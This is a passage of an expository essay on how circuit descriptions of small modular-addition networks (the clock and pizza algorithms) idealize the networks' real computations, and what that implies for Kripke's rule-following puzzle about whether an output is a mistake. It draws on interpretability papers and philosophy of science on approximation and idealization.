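# Idealization in descriptions of neural network circuits, and whether it presupposes a standard of correctness

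## An addition network and the skeptic's question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs, based on examining their internal workings. Researchers often present their results as a *circuit description*, an account of the network as carrying out named mathematical steps, such as taking cosines and adding angles. Some of the most detailed descriptions are of small networks that do arithmetic, but even these are inexact. The real network produces numbers close to cosines, so a researcher who writes "cosine" is describing a simpler system than the real one. This is *idealization*, the routine scientific practice of describing a simpler, fictional system in place of the real one. It also raises a puzzle that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982 about people doing sums. Kripke asked what makes a departure from a rule an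 error under that rule rather than correct behaviour under a different one.

### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do addition modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock whose hours are numbered 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, one subtracts 113, so 68 + 57 gives 12. Each of the two numbers has 113 possible values, which makes for 12,769 possible questions, few enough for a researcher to run the network on every one.

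A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. *Activations* are the intermediate results for a particular question, so they change from question to question. In this network, a table of weights first turns each of the two input numbers into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer combines the two lists at the position of the equals sign, where the answer will appear. Next, each of 512 units called neurons multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The last weights turn these activations into 113 scores, called *logits*, one for each possible answer. The network's output is the answer with the highest logit.

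Training starts from random weights, which give more or less random outputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the questions, 3,830 pairs, each labelled with its right answer, and kept the other 8,939 for testing. The training program measures how badly the network is doing with a number called the *loss*. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which turns the 113 logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, and one that puts nearly everything on the right answer has a loss near 0. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower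 the loss on the training questions, makes all the changes together, and starts again. Nanda and colleagues repeated this for 40,000 rounds, or epochs, with a steady pull on all weights towards zero. The labels are the only part of this procedure that depends on addition.

The network fitted its training questions early but did poorly on the rest for a long time. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, went back to the saved copies of this network. At epoch 9,400 it answered every training question correctly but only 51% of the 8,939 others. At epoch 40,000 it answered all 12,769 correctly, with an average loss of 0.00000024, which corresponds to a probability on the right answer about one four-millionth below 1.

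In Nanda and colleagues' description, the finished network treats each number as an angle, much as the hour 3 sits a quarter of the way round a clock face. It adds the two input angles and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. It scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *a* and *b* are the inputs. The score is 1 when the angles coincide and −1 when they are opposite. The network has five such clocks, each with its own speed *w*, called a *key frequency*. A single clock would not separate the right answer clearly enough from some wrong ones. On the clock where each step of 1 moves the hand 14/113 of a turn, the right answer to 68 + 57, which is 12, scores 1, and the wrong answer 20 scores 0.998. On another clock, with steps of 35/113 of a turn, 20 scores −0.990. If all five clocks count equally, 12 gets a total of 5 and 20 gets about 1.4.

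### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a person who has so far added only numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A skeptic now objects that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person always meant a different function, which Kripke names *quus*:

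- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke calls the skeptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but he argues that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. The challenge is to produce that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) notes that the skeptic grants the person a perfect memory and allows every fact about the person's mind and behaviour to be inspected.

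The skeptic does not dispute arithmetic either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is correct: it is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is the right answer to give if "plus" stands for addition. The skeptic doubts only the second. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls Kripke's word "tabair", which covers chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and tables everywhere else. If someone has never come across a table at the Eiffel Tower, their past use of "table" fits tabairs just as well.

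Kripke sets two conditions on an answer to the skeptic. The first, the *extensionality condition*, is that the fact cited must sort every possible answer to a sum into correct and incorrect, and for someone who means addition, it must sort them as addition does. One candidate is the person's dispositions, meaning what the person would in fact reply to each question. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions settle what Smith means by "plus", then 28 is correct, and Smith is computing addition without carrying and making no mistakes. Dispositions do sort the answers, but they fail the condition because they count 28 as correct when addition does not.

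The second, the *normativity condition*, is that the fact must also show what the person ought to answer, or what justifies the answer. Suppose a neurologist correctly predicts from a brain scan that Jones will say "125", which is also the answer addition gives. The prediction doesn't justify Jones's answer, because a prediction of "5" would have been just as accurate if Jones had been about to say "5". In Kripke's words, the relation between what one means and what one later does "is normative, not descriptive". Philosophers disagree about how much this condition requires, and some reject it. Kripke's skeptic considers at least ten candidate facts, including the workings of a machine that embodies addition, and rejects them all.

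Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the puzzle to trained language models, with the finite training data replacing the person's finite past. The addition network's 3,830 training labels don't determine the answers to the other 8,939 questions. Each of those has 113 possible answers, so 113 to the power of 8,939 functions fit the training data perfectly, including addition. At epoch 9,400 the network's outputs matched a different one of these functions, which agreed with addition on every training question but differed from it on about 4,400 of the others. This is a real example of a function like Kripke's quus, though a far messier one.

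The network is in one respect an easier case than the person. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all, so nobody has to guess what it will output. But whether an output is a mistake depends on the function the network is supposed to match, and a complete table of outputs does not contain that information.

### Three functions and one wrong answer

"The function the network computes" can mean three things. The *implemented function* is the exact map from inputs to outputs that the weights produce, including wrong answers. For the addition network, it is a table with 12,769 entries. The *described function* is the map the network would compute if the circuit description held exactly, with perfect cosines and perfectly added angles. The *task function* is the map the designers wanted, here addition modulo 113, which they used to generate the labels.

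A circuit description states both the function a network computes and the steps it takes to compute it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that two networks can produce all the same outputs by different steps. For this reason, the axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) require a good interpretation to stay close to the network both in its overall input-output behaviour and at every step in between. A description can therefore be wrong about the steps even when all its outputs match the network's.

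In the finished addition network, the implemented, described and task functions coincide. Exact cosines, added over the five clocks, always peak at the right answer, and the network answers every question correctly. An example where the functions differ therefore has to be hypothetical. Suppose a copy of the network with slightly damaged weights outputs 20 for 68 + 57 and is right on the other 12,768 questions. The implemented function now gives 20 for this pair. The task function still gives 12, and so does the described function, because it assumes perfect angles. Most researchers would report that the network adds angles and makes one error.

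A second researcher, a skeptic, says that the network adds angles, except that for 68 and 57 it adds eight more. This described function gives 20 for the pair and agrees with the implemented function on all 12,769 questions. The task function is now the one that differs from the other two. On this account the network makes no errors, because the function it computes is almost addition, and it computes that function perfectly.

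The second description looks contrived, as quus does, but the obvious objections to it are less decisive than they seem. 12 is the right answer to a question about addition modulo 113, but the dispute is about whether the network's outputs should be judged by that function. Objecting that the extra clause is ugly is an appeal to simplicity, and someone would have to explain why the simpler of two descriptions should set the standard for what counts as a slip, especially when the uglier one matches more of the outputs. The first researcher's report is also ambiguous. Its described function and its task function both give 12, so "slip" could mean a departure from the mechanism the researcher found in the weights or from what the designers wanted, and the example doesn't settle which.

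Larger networks make mistakes of their own, so researchers who study them need not invent wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give much the same clock description of three mid-sized language models, this time for ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One of the three, GPT-J, gets 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, which leaves 1,950 wrong. When the researchers tested the description by copying activations from one sum into another, they used only sums that the model had got right, "to reduce noise". This is a sensible way to get a clean measurement, but it means that they chose which of the model's behaviour to test partly by whether its answers were right.

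Calling something an approximation also implies a target. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) holds that several kinds of modular-addition network are "approximating" one geometric map, from a pair of angles to their sum. But the same outputs also come close to many other maps. An academic's blog post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, presents the view that a language model always follows a single complicated rule, the arithmetic of its own weights, which reduces to a simple rule on some inputs. Its errors can then be read either as signs that it never had the simple rule or as unintended slips in following it. The choice between those readings, for the damaged addition network and for GPT-J with its 1,950 wrong sums, depends on the answer to one question. When a network's outputs differ from the description,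 what justifies saying that it computes the described function badly rather than another function perfectly?

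## Where the network departs from its description

The finished addition network answers every question correctly, but it does not carry out any step of its circuit description exactly. Nanda and colleagues measured how close each step comes, mostly by the *fraction of variance explained*. To compute this, they divided the average squared gap between the network's numbers and the formula's by the variance of the network's numbers, then subtracted the result from 1. A perfect formula scores 100%, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0%. The *residue* is whatever the formula fails to reproduce.

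### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure they found the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after Joseph Fourier, who showed how to build functions out of sine and cosine waves. The five key frequencies are *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and clock *k* moves *k*/113 of a turn per step, a speed of *w* = 2π*k*/113.

The first table of weights places both inputs on each clock. It turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the horizontal and vertical positions of the hand, and does the same for *b*. On the clock with *k* = 14, the input 68 puts the hand 48/113 of the way round, at (−0.890, 0.455), and 57 puts it 7/113 of the way round, at (0.925, 0.379). The real table also contains a clear wave at a sixth frequency. The description leaves it out because later parts of the network make little use of it.

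Next, the attention layer and the neurons combine these numbers into the position of a hand that has turned through both angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

(The paper's summary of the algorithm misprints the first product as cos(*wa*) cos(*wa*), but a later passage gives it correctly.) For 68 and 57, the cosine is −0.824 − 0.173 = −0.997 and the sine is 0.421 − 0.338 = 0.083. These values give the hand's position at 55/113 of a turn, and 55 is 48 + 7.

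Multiplication is the hard step for a network, because a weight can only multiply by a constant and the identities multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. The attention layer can form some of these products because each of its four parallel parts, called heads, mixes information from *a* and *b* in shares that themselves depend on *a* and *b*. In the description, the share that goes to *a* is one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. This formula explains 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance, although it replaces an S-shaped curve with a straight line. Only two of the heads form products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly strengthen the input waves, so the products at the remaining three frequencies must come from the neurons.

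The neurons also fit the description least closely. Simple waves and products of waves at a single key frequency explain over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but not for the other 79. The later weights then form ten weighted sums of the neurons' outputs, two for each clock, approximating the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). The exact cosines and sines explain between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in these sums. Part of the mismatch is that the identity for the cosine gives its two products equal weight, while the fitted weights on the clock with *k* = 52 are 60.5 and 65.5.

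The last table of weights compares the combined hand with the position of every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

Here the network doesn't need to multiply inputs again, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each answer and the table can contain them. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from ten exact waves, the difference from the original was under 0.55% of the table's size. Adding up the five clocks gives the logit for *c*. With one fitted weight per clock, this sum explains 95% of the variance in the logits across all questions.

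The last two figures are on different scales, because the 0.55% compares sizes and variance compares squared sizes. An unexplained 5% of variance corresponds to a residue about 22% as large as the variation in the logits. The final table is therefore about forty times closer to its formula than the logits are to theirs, which suggests that most of the departure arises earlier, among the neurons. A little also comes from connections the description omits, such as a path that carries information directly to the logits, bypassing the neurons.

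### The pizza algorithm

The description fits the network only loosely in places, and it is also incomplete. It specifies the neurons' inputs and outputs but not how the neurons compute one from the other. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this step for a closely related network that adds by a different procedure.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had discovered that procedure by fixing the attention layer so that it always gives both inputs the same share. This takes away the layer's means of multiplying. Their network, which added modulo 59, still placed its inputs on clocks, but it then averaged the two positions. The average is the midpoint of a straight line between the two hands. It lies in the direction halfway between them, or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives *w*(*a* + *b*) in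 either case. Midpoints that belong to the same answer fall in a pair of opposite slices of the circle, hence the name "pizza". The score for an answer *c* on one clock is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the score from the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock" algorithm. The first factor is the same for every *c*, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest on that clock, but it shrinks all the scores when the two inputs are almost opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Since 59 is odd, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network got 32.8% of the questions right with only one of its clocks left in place, and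 91.4% with three.

On each isolated clock, the pizza formula explains at least 99.2% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explains about 75%. A description with the wrong steps can therefore still account for three quarters of what a network does, which affects how to read all the percentages above. A high percentage is much better evidence when a rival description has been tested on the same network. Even then, the result may depend on which part of the network one measures. When Yip and colleagues looked at all the logits of their own pizza network, the clock formula fitted better (98% against 86%), because weaker waves at twice each key frequency compensate for the pizza formula's weakness on opposite inputs.

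### Neurons as rectangles

Zhong and colleagues had established that the neurons double the midpoint's angle by running them on every input. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how they do it. They found that each neuron in their network responds to one main frequency and has its own offset, φ, on the circle. Its output weights form a wave whose offset is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron with offset φ adds to the logit for *c* an amount proportional to

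max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(*wc* + 2φ).

The "max" is the neuron's usual step of replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose there were a neuron for every possible offset. Their joint contribution would then be the area under a curve, which an integral gives exactly:

∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with φ running from −π to π.

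In the idealized description, infinitely many neurons compute the area under a curve, which converts the half angle to the full angle. The real network has 512 neurons shared among four clocks, so it approximates the area with rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's offset, and the neuron's weights determine its width. The offsets are unevenly spaced. On one clock, the gaps between them average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, so some rectangles overlap while others leave parts of the curve uncovered.

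Yip and colleagues ran every input through the network and found that the rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the clock. They also proved limits on this error from the weights alone. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so its height at any point can differ from that of the nearest rectangle by at most twice the distance between them. Adding up these worst cases gives a maximum error of 48% to 70%. This bound is informative because it is below 100%, but it is ten to sixteen times the real error. The difference comes from overlaps and gaps that partly cancel out, which can't be counted efficiently in the proof. The account therefore explains why the neurons produce roughly the right wave, but not why the error is as small as it is.

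The description also doesn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the description requires. Within those 100, the measured errors stayed below 10% on 82% of the clocks.

### A description with approximation built in

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a looser description that covers both clocks and pizzas. The idea is easiest to see with modulus 66 and a clock whose hand moves 11/66, or one sixth, of a turn at each step. The hand has only six possible positions, so eleven numbers share each one. A neuron that reads this clock responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Mathematicians call such a set a *coset*. If the modulus is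 67, each number has its own position, but 0, 6 and 12 are still close neighbours. A neuron responds to all of them, but less strongly the further they are from its peak. McCracken and colleagues call this run of neighbours an *approximate coset*.

Each clock narrows the answer down to one such set, and several clocks together narrow it down to a single number. With exact cosets, this is the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks carry out an approximate version. A description in terms of exact cosets would have to leave out a neuron's unequal responses to 0, 6 and 12, but the approximate description includes them as part of the mechanism. The approximate description is less detailed in another way, because it fits both the clock and pizza algorithms and so doesn't show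 which of them a network uses.

### Why inexact steps can give exact answers

The network's output depends only on which logit is highest, so the logits can be somewhat inaccurate without changing the answer. The amount of error the network can tolerate depends on the number of clocks. On a single clock, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.9985. If the right answer's cosine were 0.0008 too low and the wrong answer's 0.0008 too high, the wrong answer would score higher.

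With five clocks of equal weight, the closest rivals are the answers that are off by 16. For 68 + 57 these are 28 and 109. Each scores 0.994, 0.962, 0.341, 0.945 and −0.651 on the five clocks, for a total of 2.59. The right answer, 12, scores 5, so the gap is now 2.41. Comparing the right answer with a rival involves ten cosines, five for each answer, so each cosine could be wrong by up to 0.24 in the most damaging direction and the output would still be 12. The same tolerance holds for every question, because the scores depend only on how far an answer is from the right one.

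On this scale, if a cosine explains 93.2% of the variance, as in the worst of the ten sums, the typical error is about 0.19 on a wave that runs from −1 to 1. At 98.2% it is about 0.10. These errors are not small, but they are within the tolerance and would rarely all push toward a wrong answer at once. The comparison is rough because the clocks with *k* = 42 and 52 count about one and a half times as much as the other three in the real network, and because an average error does not show how large the worst one is. Researchers have ruled out wrong answers by running the network on every question.

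McCracken and colleagues proved a general result about such gaps. Take *m* clocks with randomly chosen frequencies, and ask for a gap larger than a fraction δ of the highest possible total, *m*. For modulus *n*, the clocks achieve this against every wrong answer with probability at least ρ if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of clocks needed thus grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The guarantee is conservative. For modulus 113 and a gap of 48% of the total, as in the example, it requires eleven clocks to ensure even odds, but the trained network works with five.

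Without such a margin, even a much closer fit can produce mostly wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed this with the language model GPT-J. They fitted a straight line through the model's internal representations of the numbers 0 to 99, which explained 99.7% of the variance. They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line and picking the number nearest to the result. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error can change which number is nearest.

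### Wrong outputs

Inexact internals are therefore distinct from wrong outputs. A network's internals are inexact when its numbers differ from the steps in its circuit description, and its outputs are wrong when the function it implements differs from the task function. The fully trained addition networks have inexact internals but answer every problem correctly. Wrong outputs occur in networks that have not finished training or have learned from bad data, and in language models that do ordinary arithmetic.

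In the original addition network, the clocks existed well before the network answered new questions correctly. According to Nanda and colleagues, it memorised its training questions in the first 1,400 epochs and built up its clocks over the next 8,000. From then until about epoch 14,000, it lost the memorised material that had been interfering with its answers to new questions.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, took this separation much further. Swaroop trained a simpler network, with 256 neurons and no attention layer, to add modulo 97. Its input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than cosines. For each neuron, Swaroop measured the strongest frequency and the offsets, then replaced the learned weights with exact waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs. The table compares the two versions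 on questions held out from training.

| Network | Real weights | Exact waves |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained on correct labels | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| Same training, when it first fits 99% of its training questions | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| Fully trained with 30% of labels wrong | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The same procedure applied to random weights scored about 1%, the level of guessing, so the procedure alone does not create the ability to add. Swaroop concludes that the networks already contain the correct algorithm and that further training sharpens it. The result shows that the right frequencies and offsets are in the weights. But the 95.8% is the accuracy of the described function. The badly trained network itself scored 0.40% on new questions, so "it adds modulo 97" is wrong almost every time as a description of its outputs there.

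Good answers from the idealized version are also weak evidence that it has the details right. In the fully trained network, the version with exact cosines at both ends scored 99.96%, as high as the version with square waves, although the real input weights look like square waves. When the neurons used a different response curve, tanh, the real network scored 99.6% but the version with exact waves scored only 0.8%, because the offsets no longer followed quite the same rule.

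GPT-J's 1,950 wrong sums are an example from a language model in ordinary use. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the model as representing a number by its position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and along a straight line. A little over half of its wrong answers are numbers, and of these, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. One possible cause is a forgotten carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but a statistical test found no significant difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to rule out carrying, which is a somewhat stronger conclusion than the test warrants.

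Kantamneni and Tegmark favour the explanation that the model goes wrong when it turns the position on the circles into scores for possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers makes the model choose the lower one more often. The geometry is consistent with this, because two numbers that differ by 10 sit at the same place on three of the four circles, those with periods 2, 5 and 10. Only the circle with period 100 and the line can separate them. In the modular network, by contrast, every clock gives all 113 answers different positions. The circuit description thus helps to explain the most common errors, even though it describes correct sums. It is still incomplete, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines two input positions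 into one.

A newer model shows the reverse of the addition network's pattern, with a correct internal step but a wrong output. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than on the circle of twelve months one might expect. It then converts the sum, 14, to February. It answers 82% of such questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours, when the interval is at most one full cycle.

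To check the model's internal sum, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from a question about months into a plain addition problem, where the model output the sum as a number. For 63% of the tested questions that the model gets wrong, the copied activations produced the correct sum (30 for the question about twenty months after October), so the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed. In the other 37%, either the addition went wrong or the copying did not transfer the sum.

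The evidence for the circles has a similar limit. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving its position on the circles only after enlarging them to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". It also suggests that the model has small circles as well as large ones because positions on a large circle are somewhat imprecise. On the circle with period 100, 17 lies very close to 16 and 18, but on the circle with period 2, which separates odd from even numbers, it is directly opposite both.

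## Approximation, idealization, noise and mistake

The claim that the addition network computes cosines can be a rough statement about the real network or an exact statement about an imaginary one. Norton (2012) draws this distinction in *Approximation and Idealization*. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the system being studied. An *idealization* is a separate system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one being studied.

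Norton's example is a body falling through a thin medium. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* is a small friction coefficient, its speed after time *t* is

*v* = (*g*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)) = *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + …

Early in the fall the first term is nearly exact, so one can write *v* = *gt*. As a statement about this body, the formula is an approximation. It becomes an idealization when one uses it to describe a second body, falling in a vacuum, for which it holds exactly.

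The statement that the addition network's logits are sums of cosines, to within 5% of the variance, is an approximation, while a network that computes exact cosines is an idealization. Researchers can build parts of such a network. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the values given by their formulas, and the altered network was a real system that stood in for the original.

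A substitute can serve one purpose and not another. Norton notes that a clay brick is a good substitute for a wooden block for studying how it stacks, but a bad one for studying how it floats. The exact-cosine network gives the same answers as the addition network, but its loss is only about a fifth as large, so it would be misleading as a guide to how much probability the addition network puts on its answers.

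### Infinitely many neurons

The layer Yip and colleagues imagined, with a neuron for every possible offset on the circle, is more plainly a fiction, because nobody could build it. Norton warns that such limits don't always produce a usable idealization. As one stretches a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinitely long cylinder that results has a ratio of 2. So 3π/4 is an excellent approximation of the ratio for long ellipsoids, even though the cylinder is a poor idealization of them.

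Taking the number of neurons to infinity can cause a similar problem. If one kept adding neurons with weights as large as the existing ones, the logits would grow without limit. The sum approaches an integral only if each neuron's weight shrinks in step with the gap between its neighbours and neighbouring neurons respond almost identically, conditions that Yip and colleagues set out. The limit is mathematically coherent, but it is hardly a neural network, because no single neuron contributes anything and only a continuous band of them does.

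For infinite limits, Norton advises keeping the formula and dropping the infinite system, since the formula already contains everything useful. That advice works here because the error figures that Yip and colleagues report compare the real layer's finite sum with the integral, and would be just as informative without any mention of an infinite layer.

### Why a false description can help

Philosophers of science have several explanations of why idealizations are useful. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, distinguish Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization, and argue that each has its own justification.

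In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and expect to restore the complications later. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss the standard example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which treated the nucleus as fixed and ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His version predicted finer details of hydrogen's spectrum and gave nearly the same results as Bohr's for slow electrons, so ignoring relativity was harmless in that case. The straight line that replaces the S-shaped curve in the addition network's attention layer fits this account, because researchers know the real curve and can put it back.

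On a strong reading of the Galilean account, which Luo and Chua trace to Michael Weisberg, the final goal is a complete representation of the system. Luo and Chua object that physicists never have one. Researchers who study a small neural network have one as soon as training ends, because they know every weight and every rule for combining them. If completeness were the goal, they would have nothing left to do. They can remove all the idealizations at once by running the network, yet Yip and colleagues hold that merely evaluating a layer on every possible input gives "zero understanding" of how it works.

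The Galilean account is still useful as a check. Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when one removes the idealizations. The high accuracy of Swaroop's idealized network with 30% wrong labels fails this check because it disappears when one restores the real weights.

On the minimalist account, which comes mainly from Michael Strevens, a good explanation isolates the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only the others, which Strevens calls "explanatory irrelevancies" in a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. The usual example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature on the assumption that its particles don't interact. Real particles do interact, but the false assumption makes it plain that their interactions hardly affect the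 result at low pressure and high temperature.

This account fits the parts that a circuit description omits, such as the path that carries information around the addition network's neurons. When Nanda and colleagues removed the path, accuracy didn't change, but the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091. They call this increase significant but ignore it because both numbers are small. The path is therefore irrelevant to explaining which answer the network gives, but relevant to explaining its loss, which rises nearly fourfold without the path. We can't use Strevens's account to classify a part as irrelevant until we have chosen what to explain.

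Other philosophers hold that some idealizations should stay even when a more accurate account is available. Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that such idealizations help because they are false. Biologists and political scientists can use the same game theory to explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments, by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Including the real genetics would make the explanation more accurate for bacteria, but it would no longer cover governments. Robert Batterman goes further and argues that some explanations would not work without their idealizations.

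The infinite layer is a good example for Potochnik. The integral shows that a layer will double the angle if its neurons cover the circle closely enough and their output offsets are twice their input offsets, whichever 512 offsets training produces. A full list of the offsets would be more accurate, but it would hide this pattern. The infinite layer is a weaker example for Batterman, because the integral reveals the pattern even if one doesn't imagine an infinite layer.

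In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models of the same thing, each with its own distortions and uses. The clock description and the looser description in terms of approximate cosets are such a pair. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend this practice in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But not every description is acceptable, since the clock and pizza descriptions attribute different steps to the same network and can't both be right about it.

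### Idealizing the parts that do the work

Strevens's account permits distortion only where it makes no difference. Several philosophers who defend mechanistic explanations, which show how a system's parts and their activities produce what the system does, also demand accuracy about whatever makes a difference. In *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation* (2015), Alan Love and Marco Nathan argue that biologists throughout the life sciences regularly depart from this standard by intentionally misrepresenting the causal relations among the parts. They conclude that biologists don't use such explanations in isolation, and that the practice has much in common with model-building in population biology.

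Love and Nathan's point matters for circuit descriptions because these are explanations of the same kind. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, by working out the functions of their parts. The description of the addition network contains a distortion like those Love and Nathan describe, because it replaces a curve in the attention layer with a straight line, and the curve helps to multiply the waves.

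A defender of Strevens can reply that the description distorts only the bend in the curve, and that the bend doesn't matter. Nanda and colleagues tested this by putting the straight line into the network, and the loss fell slightly, from 0.000000241 to 0.000000212. The reply succeeds here, but only because of the experiment, since nobody could have told from the description alone which features of the curve were irrelevant.

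Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a more general test for explanations of AI systems, meant to separate successful idealizations from deceptive ones. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a nitrogen pollution model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the Dutch one.

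Sullivan asks what purpose an idealization has, which scientific practice it belongs to, what values guide that practice, what measurable rules put the values into effect, and how the result reaches its users. She applies these questions to two popular kinds of explanation. One scores how much each input feature contributed to a decision, and the other finds a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. She finds that both often fail the minimalist standard.

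The addition network's circuit description does better, at least if its purpose is to explain which answers the network gives, because using exact cosines preserves every answer. But whether an idealization succeeds or fails is a judgment about the explanation, not about the thing it explains. When the Dutch model misled people about nitrogen, the error was in the model.

### A gas makes no mistakes

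The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives 22.4 bar. If a gauge shows a value near 22.4, a chemist concludes that the ideal gas law is too crude for this flask, not that the carbon dioxide made a mistake.

When the damaged copy of the addition network outputs 20 for 68 + 57, most researchers keep the description and say the network made a mistake. The skeptic who adds a special clause for 68 and 57 instead revises the description to fit the network, as the chemist does with the gas. Idealization gives no reason to prefer either reaction, because it sets a standard of accuracy or usefulness for descriptions but no standard for the system they describe. This matters for Kripke's puzzle because the philosopher Jerry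 Fodor answered Kripke by comparing the idealization of a person's dispositions with the idealization of a gas.

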